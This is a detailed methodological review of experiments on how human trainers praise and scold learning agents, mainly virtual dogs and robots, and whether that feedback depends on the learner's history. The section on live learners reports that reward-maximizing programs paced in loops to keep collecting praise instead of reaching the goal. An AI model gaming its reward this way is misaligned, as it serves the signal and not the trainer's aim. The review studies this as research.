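The finding comes from a small group and from one of many comparisons, which also included gender, political views and a question about gambling. The pattern also isn't consistent across the two experiments. In Experiment 2a, dog owners gave the dog a higher total than other people did for walking the garden loop at the end. Ho warns against drawing definite conclusions about individual differences from these results.

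### The same loop with and without a history

On the last day of Experiment 2a and the second-to-last day of Experiment 2b, the dog took six steps: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left, back to the start. Four were correct and two were wrong. A trainer who says "Good dog!" to every correct step and "Bad dog" to every wrong one gives a net score of +1. People in Experiment 1a had scored the same six steps taken by different dogs, so there are three totals to compare.

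| | No history (1a) | After two perfect days (2a) | After seven perfect days (2b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 39 | 37 | 41 |
| Average net score for the loop | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.83 to 1.61 | 0.31 to 1.06 | −0.17 to 0.55 |
| Trainers whose net score was positive | 36 | 24 | 21 |

The total falls as the dog's good record gets longer, as one would expect if trainers hold an experienced dog to a higher standard. But each column comes from a different group of people, recruited for a separate experiment rather than randomly assigned. The task also changed. In Experiment 1a, the six moves came from six dogs in scattered order, while in the other two experiments a familiar dog walked the loop in one go and the trainer could watch it go wrong. The confidence interval for Experiment 2a overlaps both of the others, and only the difference between the first and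 last columns is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the averages.

The total could have fallen because of weaker praise, harsher punishment or both, but a rough calculation suggests weaker praise, at least between Experiments 2a and 2b. In Experiment 2a, the three intermediate steps at 0.65 each add up to about 1.95 points, which leaves about −1.3 for the loop's other three steps. In Experiment 2b, the intermediate steps add up to about 1.29, which leaves about −1.1. So trainers who had watched seven perfect days seem to have been no harsher about the dog going into the garden than trainers who had watched two. These figures ignore small differences between the intermediate steps, but allowing for them doesn't reverse the result.

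The total of 0.19 is not significantly different from zero, but this does not support the advantage model, which predicts a clearly negative total because a perfect dog's right steps earn no praise to offset the punishment for entering the garden. Trainers in Experiment 2b still gave enough praise to cancel out that punishment.

### What trainers thought of the dog's progress

Trainers might have kept praising because they hadn't noticed how good the dog had become. Ho and colleagues could check this because they asked trainers at the end of each day to rate the dog's ability and, from day 2 on, its improvement since the day before.

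The ability ratings closely followed the dog's true chance of taking a right step, with an average correlation of 0.95 in Experiment 2a and 0.93 over the first five days of Experiment 2b. Trainers therefore had a good idea of how the dog was doing relative to other days. But a correlation doesn't show that they rated a perfect dog as perfect. A trainer who never gave a rating above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 could still have a correlation of 1, and if she thought the dog would err one time in five, some praise from her would be consistent with the advantage model.

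Ratings of improvement were less accurate, with average correlations of 0.44 in Experiment 2a and 0.49 in Experiment 2b. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more of the learner's behavior to judge a change than to judge a level. Judging a change also means comparing two uncertain estimates, so the result carries the errors of both.

In 2015, however, Ho and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for improvement, from the same 37 people, and Ho repeats this figure in the thesis. Neither the 2019 article nor the earlier reports explain the difference. The researchers changed how they averaged the correlations, using a standard transformation that stretches values near 1. But that would normally raise an average slightly, as it seems to have done for ability (from 0.93 to 0.95), so it can't explain a fall from 0.85 to 0.44.

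Day 8 is one possible explanation, though this is only a guess. The dog's loop that day didn't come from the rule that generated its other steps, so an analyst has to leave the day out or choose a value for it. Everyone could see that the dog had got worse, and one such day among seven ratings can raise a correlation a great deal. The 2b figure of 0.49, which covers only days 1 to 5 and so includes no loop, is close to the later figure for 2a.

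The two kinds of rating correspond to two ways in which feedback could depend on the dog's history. Trainers need to know the dog's ability to compare each step with its current habits, and its improvement to give differential feedback. Ho points out in the thesis that people who reward improvement and punish stagnation would cut their rewards once the dog had learned the task. Trainers did cut their rewards, but they still gave 0.43 for a right step to a dog that had been perfect for a week and was therefore no longer improving.

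The researchers recorded each trainer's opinion of the dog alongside her scores, so they could have tested more directly whether the trainers who thought the dog had stopped improving were the ones whose praise faded. They don't report this comparison. Asking about improvement every day may also have encouraged trainers to think about progress more than they otherwise would have.

### Time or skill

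As the days went by, the dog got better, but the trainer had also scored more steps and praised the same three steps more often. Ho and colleagues had no group whose dog stayed equally bad throughout or was perfect from day 1, so the overall decline in praise they found could be due to the dog's skill or to the passage of time.

In Experiment 2b, the dog performed perfectly from day 5 to day 11, yet praise kept falling, so the dog's actual skill can't be the whole explanation. The advantage model could reasonably explain this if praise depends on the trainer's belief about the dog's skill, since a habit looks more solid after seven perfect days than after one. But that implies a steeper decline than the one observed. A trainer who starts out undecided and learns only from the perfect days might put the chance of a mistake at one in six after the four right steps of day 5, and at one in thirty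 after all 28 right steps up to day 11. Her praise should then fall by four fifths, but the fitted line falls by about 0.28, which is less than half of its level on day 5.

Physical tiredness is an unlikely cause, since trainers in Experiment 2b scored at most 64 steps, compared with 720 Tetris placements in the experiment by Knox and colleagues. Boredom is more plausible, because the dog took the same four steps on each of seven days. Trainers had to give a score to continue, so a bored trainer might well leave the slider nearer the middle.

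Trainers had another reason to hold back, because Ho and colleagues told them that their bonus depended on how well the dog later walked the path three times on its own. A trainer might therefore reduce the treats to get the dog used to working without them. In 2015 Ho and colleagues wrote that some trainers seemed to be trying to "wean" the dog off rewards. They also suggested that a trainer may take into account what the dog has already learned, and so praise a step less once the dog has learned it. Under either explanation, her opinion of the step itself could be the same on day 12 as on day 3.

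Experiment 2b included a relapse that could have helped to separate these explanations. On day 13 the dog's chance of taking a right step fell back to 45 percent, the same as on day 3. If trainers compared the dog with its recent habits, they should have punished a given mistake more harshly on day 13 than on day 3, which none of the other explanations predicts. Neither the 2019 article nor the thesis analyzes the feedback from day 13. Ho mentions the relapse only to say that more trainers might have stopped rewarding the dog if it hadn't happened. Even with that analysis, the comparison would be imperfect, because trainers had watched the dog walk through the garden the day before and may already have lowered their opinion of it.

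## The same walk judged after bad, middling and good behavior

The experiments by Ho and colleagues could not separate the dog's growing skill from the passage of time. MacGlashan and colleagues designed their 2017 experiment to separate the two. Every trainer watched three walks and scored the same step at the start of the third. The groups differed in how well the dog had behaved before that step.

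### Three walks with a scripted dog

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without walking on the green ones. They told people that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them by going left, then up, and then to the goal, but took longer than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

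Everyone scored the alright dog's first move, a step to the left. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the grid in their simulation as essentially an expanded version of this one, and there the start and the goal lie on the same edge with the forbidden cells between them. If the smaller grid had the same layout, the shortest permitted route begins with a step up, and a step left takes the dog away from the goal. Going left is permitted, but it wastes time.

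After every step, the trainer set a slider that started in the middle. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and a scolding to praise and treats. The researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The dog followed a script, so the scores had no effect on it. In the first two walks, one group of trainers saw the bad route, another saw the alright route and another saw the good route. In the third walk, every group saw the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues call these groups improving, steady and degrading.

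Only the first step of the third walk allows a clean comparison. All the dogs started on the same tile, so every trainer had already seen twice what her dog did there. After one step to the left, the dog was on a tile where trainers in the improving and degrading groups had never seen it, so they didn't know how it usually behaved from there.

### Praise in one group, scolding in two

| First step of the third walk | Improving (after two bad walks) | Steady (after two alright walks) | Degrading (after two good walks) |
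|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 |
| Median score | 24 | −23.5 | −18 |
| Standard deviation | 22.2 | 24.6 | 20.7 |
| Test of whether scores differ from zero | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

On the slider that Ho and colleagues used, "Good dog!" was halfway between doing nothing and the top of the scale, and "Bad dog" was halfway between doing nothing and the bottom. If the labels were in the same places here, at 25 and −25, the typical trainer in the improving group rated the step roughly "Good dog!", while the typical trainer in the steady group rated the same step "Bad dog".

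The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01). The improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ reliably from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how large these differences are in standard units, but their published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large. Assuming groups of equal size, d is about 1.2 between the improving and steady groups (28.1 points against a spread of 23.4), about 0.96 between the improving and degrading groups, and about 0.33 between the steady and degrading groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.2 means that a random trainer from the improving group would score the step higher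 than a random trainer from the steady group about four times in five.

The evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the evidence that the improving group praised the dog. MacGlashan and colleagues expected praise, so they planned a one-sided test, which checks only for scores above zero. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The mean of 9.8 is also far below the median of 24. The upper half of the scores must average at least 24, so the lower half must average about −4 or less. Some trainers in the improving group therefore scolded the dog for the same step that most of the group praised.

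The paper does not give the number of trainers in each group, either in the text or in the caption of the plot of individual scores. The published test statistics imply about 15 to 30 per group if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, but this estimate is rough because the gaps between the means and medians show that the scores were skewed. With 20 trainers per group, the experiment could easily detect a difference as large as the one between the improving and steady groups. But if the true difference between scores for the step after alright walks and after good walks is d = 0.33, an experiment of that size would miss it more than 80% of the time.

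### What each model gets wrong

A fixed-reward trainer gives the step the same score whatever the dog did before, so the three groups' averages should have differed only by chance. The gap is too large for that. Under the optimality-label model, the step is "wrong" in all three groups because a better one was available. That fits the scolding in the steady and degrading groups, but not the praise in the improving group. Trainers in this model can make mistakes, but they would have to mistake the step for the right one far more often after bad walks than after other walks, and nothing in the model would cause that.

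The advantage model, which scores an action by how much better it is than what the agent usually does, predicts praise in the improving group, a score of zero in the steady group and punishment in the degrading group. It is right about the improving group and about the sign of the degrading group's scores, but wrong about the steady group, which gave the lowest scores of the three. Zero is the model's most precise prediction here, because a dog that always takes the detour is doing exactly as well as usual when it takes it again, however much the trainer cares about speed or green tiles.

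A general tendency toward mild disapproval would not explain the degrading group's score. If people compared the dog with its habits but gave every score lower than the model predicts by the same amount, the improving group would still score highest, but the degrading group should score below the steady group. It scored 7.5 points above it. The size of this mismatch depends on how much trainers value the three routes. Suppose the values are 0, 6 and 10, like those of the three actions in the earlier example. Going from bad to alright is then a gain of 6, and going from good to alright is a loss of 4. Since the improving group scored 28.1 points above the steady group, the degrading group should have scored about 19 points below it, at around −37. It actually scored −10.8, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, even in small groups.

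The prediction changes if trainers care mostly about the green tiles. MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation gives +5 at the goal and −1 for each forbidden cell, and one of their learning algorithms cuts a reward by 1 percent for each step of delay. With these values, on the simulation's larger grid, walking straight through the forbidden cells is worth about −1.1, a detour two steps longer than necessary about 4.5, and the shortest permitted route about 4.6. A trainer with these values would praise the change from bad to alright and barely notice the change from good to alright. That fits the small difference between the steady and degrading groups. But it makes the scolding in the steady group harder to explain, because the steady dog's only fault was slowness, which such a trainer would hardly mind.

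MacGlashan and colleagues made a weaker prediction than the advantage model does. In the earlier version of the paper, they write that they expected more positive feedback after bad walks than after alright or good ones, and the results match this. The experiment therefore supports the hypothesis they set out to test, that feedback depends on what the agent usually does. It gives much less support to the formula they then used to represent that feedback.

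The steady group's scores fit policy shaping, the behavior analysts' technique of praising an imperfect action at first and punishing it later. Once earlier training has made a dog "alright", the trainer stops rewarding it for being alright and demands more. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage also produces policy shaping, but their argument covers only agents that habitually take the worst or the best action. The steady group tested an agent that habitually takes the middle action. The advantage of that action is zero, while a trainer who uses policy shaping as the paper defines it would already be punishing it.

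The praise in the improving group does not quite match the formula either. The formula assumes that the dog returns to its usual policy after the step. A dog that usually walks through the green tiles would presumably step left, turn around and walk through them anyway, so the step gains nothing. The trainers who praised it probably expected the dog to continue along the alright route, which they had seen in the examples. But if they thought the dog now usually took that route, the advantage would be zero, because the step would be part of the dog's usual behavior. Their praise makes sense if they valued the step by the dog's new behavior and compared it with the dog's old behavior. That is closer to differential feedback than to an advantage, which uses a single policy for both parts of the comparison.

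### Contrast, labels and obedience

Even if we set the formula aside, people might have scored the step differently for reasons other than comparing it with the dog's habits. Three other explanations also predict praise after two bad walks:

| What the trainer responds to | After two bad walks | After two alright walks | After two good walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with whatever she has just seen | Higher score | No change | Lower score |
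| The label: her dog is "bad", "alright" or "good" | Pleasant surprise | As expected | Disappointment |
| Whether the dog seems to obey her | Praise, since scolding seems to have worked | Harshest, since the dog has ignored her twice | Milder, since this is a first offense |

A contrast effect is a shift in how good something seems because of what came just before it, as when lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice water. In this experiment, contrast predicts the same order of scores as the advantage model does. But under a contrast effect, two bad walks by a different dog would also make this dog's detour look better, while a trainer who compares a dog with its own habits should ignore what another dog did. MacGlashan and colleagues had no group that watched a different dog first, so they can't separate the two explanations.

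Two features of the design make a pure contrast effect somewhat less likely. The slider returned to the middle before every step, so trainers did not start from their last score. Trainers had also seen an example of each kind of walk before training, so they all knew a worse and a better route when they judged the alright one. Like the advantage model, contrast also has difficulty explaining the degrading group, because it predicts that the step should look worse after two good walks than after two alright ones.

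The label is harder to rule out as an explanation. It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers told each trainer which kind of dog she had or only that it would be one of the three kinds. If a trainer knew that her dog was "bad", any walk that avoided the green would have been better than she had reason to expect, and she might have praised it without paying much attention to the first two walks. Presumably the label always agreed with the first two walks, so either could have produced the praise. The researchers could have separated the two by giving some trainers no label, or by telling some of them that a dog about to walk through the green was "alright".

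If trainers relied on the label, their feedback would still be policy-dependent, because the label is information about what the dog usually does. But the experiment would then not show that people work out a learner's ability by watching, as they must in ordinary training, where nobody tells them how good it is. The daily ratings of the dog's ability collected by Ho and colleagues suggest that people can, since those ratings closely followed its actual chance of taking a right step. The labels may also have made the purpose of the experiment easy to guess. People who hear that dogs come in three grades, and then see a dog of one grade behave like another, may well conclude that they should respond to the change. The labels did not fully determine the scores, though, since the typical trainer in two of the three groups scolded the dog for the detour, which the researchers called "alright".

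Obedience is the only explanation in the table that predicts the actual order of the average scores, with the steady group lowest. A trainer in the steady group who disliked the detour had probably scolded the dog for it on both earlier walks. The dog was following a script, so it took the detour a third time, and many people would respond by punishing it more severely. A trainer in the degrading group saw a single lapse by a dog that had done well twice. In the improving group, the dog walked through the green twice, presumably to scoldings, and then stayed off it, as if the scoldings had worked. Predicting the order correctly is only weak evidence for this explanation, since the difference between the steady and degrading groups may be due to chance.

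Scores from the first two walks would help test it, but the paper reports scores only for the first step of the third walk. If trainers in the steady group gave the step left about −18 on both the first and third walks, they were probably applying a fixed standard to it. If they started near zero and became harsher, they were probably reacting to a dog that ignored them. Scores from the first walk would also provide a missing baseline, showing how people score the step before they have seen the dog do anything.

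### One step, and a robot with an expert trainer

The experiment tested a middling action in one task. The dog never repeated a good action until it became routine, so the results do not show whether praise for a good action fades. The dog also did not regress by different amounts, so they do not show whether people punish a large fall more than a small one. MacGlashan and colleagues write in their introduction that the advantage captures properties of human feedback "like diminishing returns, rewarding improvement", but their experiment tested only whether people reward improvement.

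Each trainer also belonged to just one group, so nobody scored the same step before and after the dog's habits changed. The researchers inferred that feedback depends on the dog's policy by comparing different people. This method is sound if people are assigned to groups at random, but the researchers don't report how they assigned people to the three groups.

In the second half of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues used their COACH algorithm to train a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot. The trainer pressed buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller to give scores of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviors, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it, each in less than two minutes. The trainer was a co-author who knew the theory and deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns for every behavior, so the demonstration isn't evidence of how untrained people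 give feedback.

One robot scenario illustrates what fading praise could do to a learner that expects a fixed standard. The researchers used TAMER, which treats each score as an example of the action's fixed reward, and gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw the ball. Next they trained it to drive forward when it saw only an orange-topped cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward, because TAMER took the one small reward as evidence that staying still was worth less than it had estimated. A trainer who lets her praise fade could cause the same failure without meaning to. The researchers built this scenario to expose the problem, so it doesn't show whether ordinary trainers let their praise fade.

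### How later papers describe the finding

The data support a fairly narrow claim. Most people who had heard how good virtual dogs could be and watched two bad walks praised an imperfect first step, while most people who had watched alright or good walks scolded the same step. The paper's abstract goes further, stating that the results show the assumption of policy-independent feedback "to be false". This is fair if the assumption is that feedback never depends on the agent's policy, since one clear exception disproves that. The earlier version's abstract also called policy-dependent feedback "commonplace", which one task can't establish, and the word is not in the final abstract.

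Later papers have used the idea more loosely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes how people trained Deep COACH, a version of the algorithm that uses deep neural networks, to navigate to a goal and patrol a perimeter. It calls the trainers' feedback policy-dependent "in that it gradually decreases" as the agent approaches the desired behavior. Tiredness, boredom or a belief that the agent no longer needs help could also explain this decrease. Toward the end of training, though, feedback rose for a while to correct occasional forgetting, then almost stopped once the agent was behaving correctly, which counts against simple tiredness. A trainer who compares the agent with its usual behavior would give feedback in this pattern, but so would one who applies a fixed standard and responds only when something goes wrong. The 2017 experiment was an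 attempt to get stronger evidence by comparing scores for the same step.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the review from August 2026, gives the broadest version of the claim, stating that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence "rather than absolute performance". The steady group contradicts the second half of that claim, because its trainers scolded the dog even though they saw neither improvement nor decline. This suggests that an absolute standard mattered to them as well. The review also states that the same action may receive different feedback at different levels of competence. The experiment found such a difference between dogs that had been bad and dogs that had been alright or good, but not between alright and good dogs. The review does not mention the task, the number of trainers, the labels or the scolding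 in the steady group.

This is a little surprising, because the review is careful about other kinds of evidence. It flags mathematical guarantees it could not verify, and it downgrades one method whose proof later researchers showed to be wrong. It also does not treat the comparison with an advantage as established for signals other than human feedback. But it takes the experimental finding about human feedback as given and makes it the family's "central insight". A reader of the review alone could not tell that the finding rests on one step of one walk.

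### Has anyone repeated it?

A search of one preprint archive found no study that repeated the three-group design. The search was not exhaustive, so a replication could exist in a thesis or a journal. The other experiments with virtual dogs do not replicate the design. Ho and colleagues never compared groups that had seen different walks in the same number of sessions, and their experiments are not fully independent of the three-group study because Mark Ho and Michael Littman worked on both projects. The later experiment by Sarin and Cushman used a different task, in which teachers guided learners' choices with evaluative feedback alone.

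The advantage model predicts that trainers will punish a dog's misbehavior more harshly when its earlier behavior was better, but neither set of dog experiments found this. Ho and colleagues' trainers seem to have been no harsher after seven perfect days than after two, and MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers were no harsher after two good walks than after two alright ones. Neither result is precise enough to rule out a modest increase in harshness.

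The most similar study is *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), in which people trained virtual dogs that learned from their scores. The screen showed the dog's current policy and its current estimate of how good each action was, so trainers did not have to guess the dog's habits from a few walks. To test whether people changed their feedback as the dog learned, the researchers shuffled the order of each trainer's scores for each action on each garden tile, then gave the shuffled scores to simulated learners. None of them learned the target policy.

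If a trainer always gives the same score for the same action on the same tile, shuffling her scores changes nothing, so a simulated learner should do as well with the shuffled scores as with the originals. Trainers whose own dogs succeeded must therefore have changed their scores over time, in an order that mattered for learning. Like the 2017 experiment, the test holds the action and the situation constant, but over many steps instead of one.

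But the test does not show which way the scores changed. A trainer who praised an action less as the dog adopted it would fail the shuffling test, and so would one who praised it more each time the dog hesitated. Scores could also change because the trainer was learning. People training an unfamiliar dog may try mild praise, see that it doesn't work, and switch to treats, without comparing an action with what the dog usually does. A scripted dog gives them no reason to do this, because nothing they try changes its behavior. With a dog that learns, the trainer's scores and the dog's behavior affect each other.

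## Trainers teaching learners that respond to them

In the last three experiments of their 2019 article, Ho and colleagues replaced the scripted dog with programs that learned from each score before taking the next step. The yard, the task and the promised bonus stayed the same. Each experiment had 180 trainers, about 30 for each of six learning programs, and training lasted ten game days. A day ended when the learner reached the house or had taken ten steps. Trainers pressed one of five buttons, labeled shock, scold, do nothing, praise and biscuit, instead of using the slider.

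Four of the programs tried to collect as much reward as possible. Two were model-free, meaning they estimated from experience how much reward each step brings. The other two were model-based, meaning they had a map of the yard and calculated the route with the most reward. Each type came in a neutral version, which initially valued untried steps at zero, and an optimistic version, which initially valued them highly and so tried more of them.

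The remaining two programs treated each score as evidence about the route the trainer wanted. One started with equal odds on all 2,592 ways of assigning a move to each tile. The other considered only the 398 that would be best if the tiles had some combination of the values +1, 0 and −1. Both used the optimality-label model with labels of varying strength, in which a score of f multiplied the odds that the step was correct by e^(2f). That factor is about 7.4 for a biscuit, 2.7 for praise and 1 for doing nothing.

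In Experiment 3a, the dog took its learned step 80 percent of the time and some other step 20 percent of the time, because a learner that never tries anything new can get stuck. In Experiment 3b, it always took its learned step. Experiment 3c kept the random steps but replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old boy with muddy shoes. Trainers had to teach him to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without walking on the white carpet, using buttons that gave feedback ranging from harsh scolding to high praise.

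Ho and colleagues also simulated 1,000 teachers for each program to check that ten days were enough. All six programs learned the task from simulated teachers that punished steps backward or into the garden and gave a large reward only for reaching the house. Teachers that praised every correct step succeeded mainly with the two programs that treat scores as evidence. So a human trainer could have succeeded with any of the programs by choosing the right scores.

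### Praise for a learner that exploits it

Human trainers taught all six programs to stay on the path, but the reward-maximizing programs mostly didn't go into the house. They walked back and forth or in circles, repeatedly collecting praise for the same correct steps. Programs that were better at maximizing reward were harder to train. In all three experiments, trainers had less success with the model-based programs, which plan ahead, than with the model-free ones.

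The trainers did not reduce their praise in response. Ho and colleagues compared the scores the two families of program received for the three intermediate steps and found no overall difference in Experiment 3a (p = 0.86), Experiment 3b (p = 0.36) or Experiment 3c. Model-based programs did receive slightly more praise than model-free ones in Experiment 3a, and reward-maximizers received slightly more for steps near the house in Experiment 3b. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's discussion, that people gave more reward to reward-maximizing learners.

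Trainers could also have stopped the loops by punishing steps backward or into the garden more severely. The article analyzes only the praise for correct steps, so it doesn't show whether punishments grew, but they evidently didn't grow enough to cancel the reward from looping. Analyzing the punishments would have helped test the advantage model's most distinctive prediction, that trainers punish a competent learner's mistakes more harshly, because live learners make many mistakes that no experimenter planned.

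The loops are evidence against the exact advantage model, which predicts no praise for habitual steps, such as those of a dog that always steps forward from one tile and back from the next. A trainer who was slow to notice the habit might praise it for a while, but these programs were still looping at the end of training. The model-based programs also gave the newest score 90 percent of the weight in their estimate of a step's reward, so if trainers had stopped praising the loop, these programs would soon have stopped looping.

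The loops don't favor either of the two policy-independent models, because they would arise whether trainers labeled actions or gave each step a fixed numeric score without considering how a learner might exploit it.

Ho and colleagues report no ratings of these learners' ability, so we don't know how the trainers interpreted the pacing. Some may have thought the dog was confused and needed clearer praise. Giving clearer praise would be a reasonable response to a learner that treats praise as information.

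### How fast praise faded

Praise for the intermediate steps declined in all three experiments, but more slowly than with the scripted dog, when it fell by 0.034 and 0.047 a day.

| | Experiment 3a | Experiment 3b | Experiment 3c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Dog | Dog | Boy |
| Steps taken at random | 20% | None | 20% |
| Scores analyzed | 6,830 | 7,418 | 6,789 |
| Fitted starting level for the first step | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
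| Change per day | −0.009 | −0.027 | −0.010 |
| Extra praise for each step closer to the goal | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

Between day 1 and day 10, praise fell by about 13 percent in Experiments 3a and 3c and by about 40 percent in Experiment 3b. All three declines are statistically significant. If the buttons had the same values as the marks on the slider, a fall of 0.08 means about one trainer in six moved down by a single button during training.

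Comparing Experiments 3a and 3b helps show whether praise fades with time or with skill. Both had ten days, the same buttons and the same yard, but praise fell three times as fast when the dog never took random steps. The advantage model predicts a difference in this direction. Each of the three tiles offers two or three moves, so a learner moving at random gets these steps wrong between half and two thirds of the time. If the learner masters the path but still takes a random step one time in five, its chance of a mistake never drops below 20 percent, and the model predicts that praise will fall by 60 to 70 percent. Without random steps, it predicts that praise will disappear. The observed declines were much smaller, and each experiment had different participants, but time alone can't explain why the declines differed so much.

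Within Experiment 3b, however, the kind of learner made no detectable difference to how fast praise fell (p = 0.30). The programs that treat scores as evidence soon walked straight to the house, while many of the others kept looping. If trainers reduced their praise because the learner had become reliable, praise should have fallen faster for the programs that walked straight there. But judging from the published standard errors, the test would often miss a difference of about 0.01 a day between the two kinds of learner, which is more than a third of the average decline. All the learners had also learned to stay on the path, so they differed less in the three steps that Ho and colleagues analyzed than in whether they finished the walk. Still, the result doesn't fit neatly with the contrast between Experiments 3a and 3b, and the article gives no way to reconcile them.

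Trainers of live learners gave significantly more praise for steps closer to the house in all three experiments (p < 0.001 each), with the third step earning between 0.11 and 0.16 more than the first (last row of the table). This strengthens the weak evidence from the scripted experiments, and again favors a fixed reward over a plain right-or-wrong label. The advantage model can also explain the pattern here, because a live learner probably masters the early steps first, leaving the later ones less habitual and more worth praising. The scripted dog was equally likely to go wrong at every step, so its trainers lacked this reason to praise later steps more, which may be why the gradient was weaker.

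### Teachers who choose between instructing and evaluating

Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle of Brown University studied live teaching in a different task, where people taught a simulated robot the norms of a healthcare setting. Teachers could either instruct the robot or evaluate an action it proposed. According to *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), 89.5 percent of teachers used both methods, and their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much evidence of learning they had seen. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* similarly reports that people chose between the methods according to the robot's perceived expertise and progress.

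These teachers were clearly responding to the robot's current behavior, but the finding concerns which method they picked, not whether a teacher who had come to expect good proposals gave the same proposal a lower score. It does suggest another way in which a record of scores could be misread. If a teacher switches from evaluating to instructing whenever the robot struggles, her scores will appear and disappear as the robot's skill changes, even if she judges every proposal by the same standard.

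Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that teachers respond to their own emerging trust in the robot. That trust may depend on more than the robot's performance. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested whether teaching itself affects trust and, as the title indicates, concluded that it does. If so, a teacher's strategy could change over a session even if the robot hardly improves.

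Spoken feedback seems to depend on history too. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues recorded what people said to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. The comments varied with the robot's past performance and often came before it had finished an action. Those early comments make live feedback harder to analyze, because a "good" spoken halfway through an action could refer to the current choice, the previous one or what the trainer expects next.

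### Noticing that the agent has changed

Trainers can adapt their feedback to an agent's policy only as far as they perceive that policy. Ho and colleagues' trainers judged the scripted dog's ability well, but the yard had only nine tiles and the dog started on the same one every day. In a larger environment, a trainer sees the agent in only a few of the situations it could face.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can tell if an agent has improved after they corrected it. The agent moved around a grid, earning points for picking up blue and green balls and losing points for picking up red ones or stepping in lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it and marked the actions they would have chosen instead. The system then picked, from a small set of policies trained in advance, the one that best matched all their corrections so far.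 Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

The analysis covers 280 people in four groups. One group of 69 saw no demonstration and received every update automatically. The other three groups saw the two policies on the board they had just given feedback on (62 people), on a randomly chosen board (76), or on the board where the policies' scores differed most (73). The researchers determined which policy was really better by averaging each policy's score over 18 boards.

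When an update had made the agent worse, participants who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0 percent of the time, which is below chance. Participants who saw the board with the greatest contrast chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time (p = 0.0002). Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps.

People probably made some of those errors even though they correctly judged what they saw. In the group that received every update, the new policy did better on the familiar board 74 percent of the time, but better on average across all the boards only 65 percent of the time. So at least 9 percent of all updates improved the agent's play on the board the trainer was watching without improving it overall. That is about a quarter of the 35 percent that brought no overall improvement. If the same was true in the other groups, even someone who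 judged the familiar board perfectly would have kept these updates. Many errors would still remain, and these could be due to wishful thinking or to differences that people failed to notice.

These participants suggested actions and did not give scores, so the study has no direct evidence about praise. But we can infer how such errors would affect a trainer who scores each action against what she believes the agent usually does. In the earlier example, the best action is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. Suppose the agent takes the best action half the time, but the trainer wrongly believes that her teaching has raised the rate to 90 percent. She will give the best action 1 instead of 5, and the worst −9 instead of −5. Because she praises too little and scolds too much, her scores will appear to fit the model poorly even though she is using its rule.

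However, Solomon and colleagues' participants rated the agent they had trained below themselves on average. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant equal skill, the mean rating was 3.64 in the greatest-contrast group and 3.13 in the familiar-board group. People seem able to overestimate how much an agent has improved while still having a low opinion of its skill, so feedback that rewards improvement could be inaccurate where feedback that compares an action with the agent's usual behavior is not.

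### What a live learner adds and costs

A live learner responds to the trainer's scores, as a real dog would, and its behavior changes unevenly. The reward-maximizing dogs learned the path and then paced along it, so trainers had to decide how to respond to a mixture of progress and misbehavior that never occurred in the scripted experiments.

The drawback of responsive learners is that every trainer sees a different agent, though this matters less in the dog's small yard than it would in Tetris. Each trainer in the three experiments scored about 40 correct intermediate steps, or about 13 for each of the three steps, so researchers can compare her early scores with her late ones. Comparisons between trainers are harder. If trainers with skilled dogs gave less praise, their dogs' skill may have led them to praise less, or sparing praise may have taught the dogs faster.

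A scripted robot avoids this problem. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot playing the card game Set, in which a player looks for three matching cards among twelve. Every trainer scored the same 34 selections from 1 to 10, so differences in their scores come from the trainers, not the robot. The script also included equally good failed attempts that followed different earlier attempts. On one board, the robot's first attempt had two of the three correct cards and satisfied one of the four matching rules. On another, it made an equally close attempt after a slightly worse one. A trainer who rewards improvement should score the attempt on the second board higher.

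Georgiou and colleagues were studying how much partial credit people give, and did not make this comparison. Their formula predicts a trainer's scores using only how close the current selection is to the solution. It explained 84 percent of the variation in a typical trainer's scores, which limits how much the robot's history could have mattered. But part of that fit comes from the easy distinction between correct selections, which averaged 9.87, and failures, which averaged 4.20. The researchers had also told people that the robot would not adjust its behavior during the session, and a trainer who expects no improvement has less reason to reward it.

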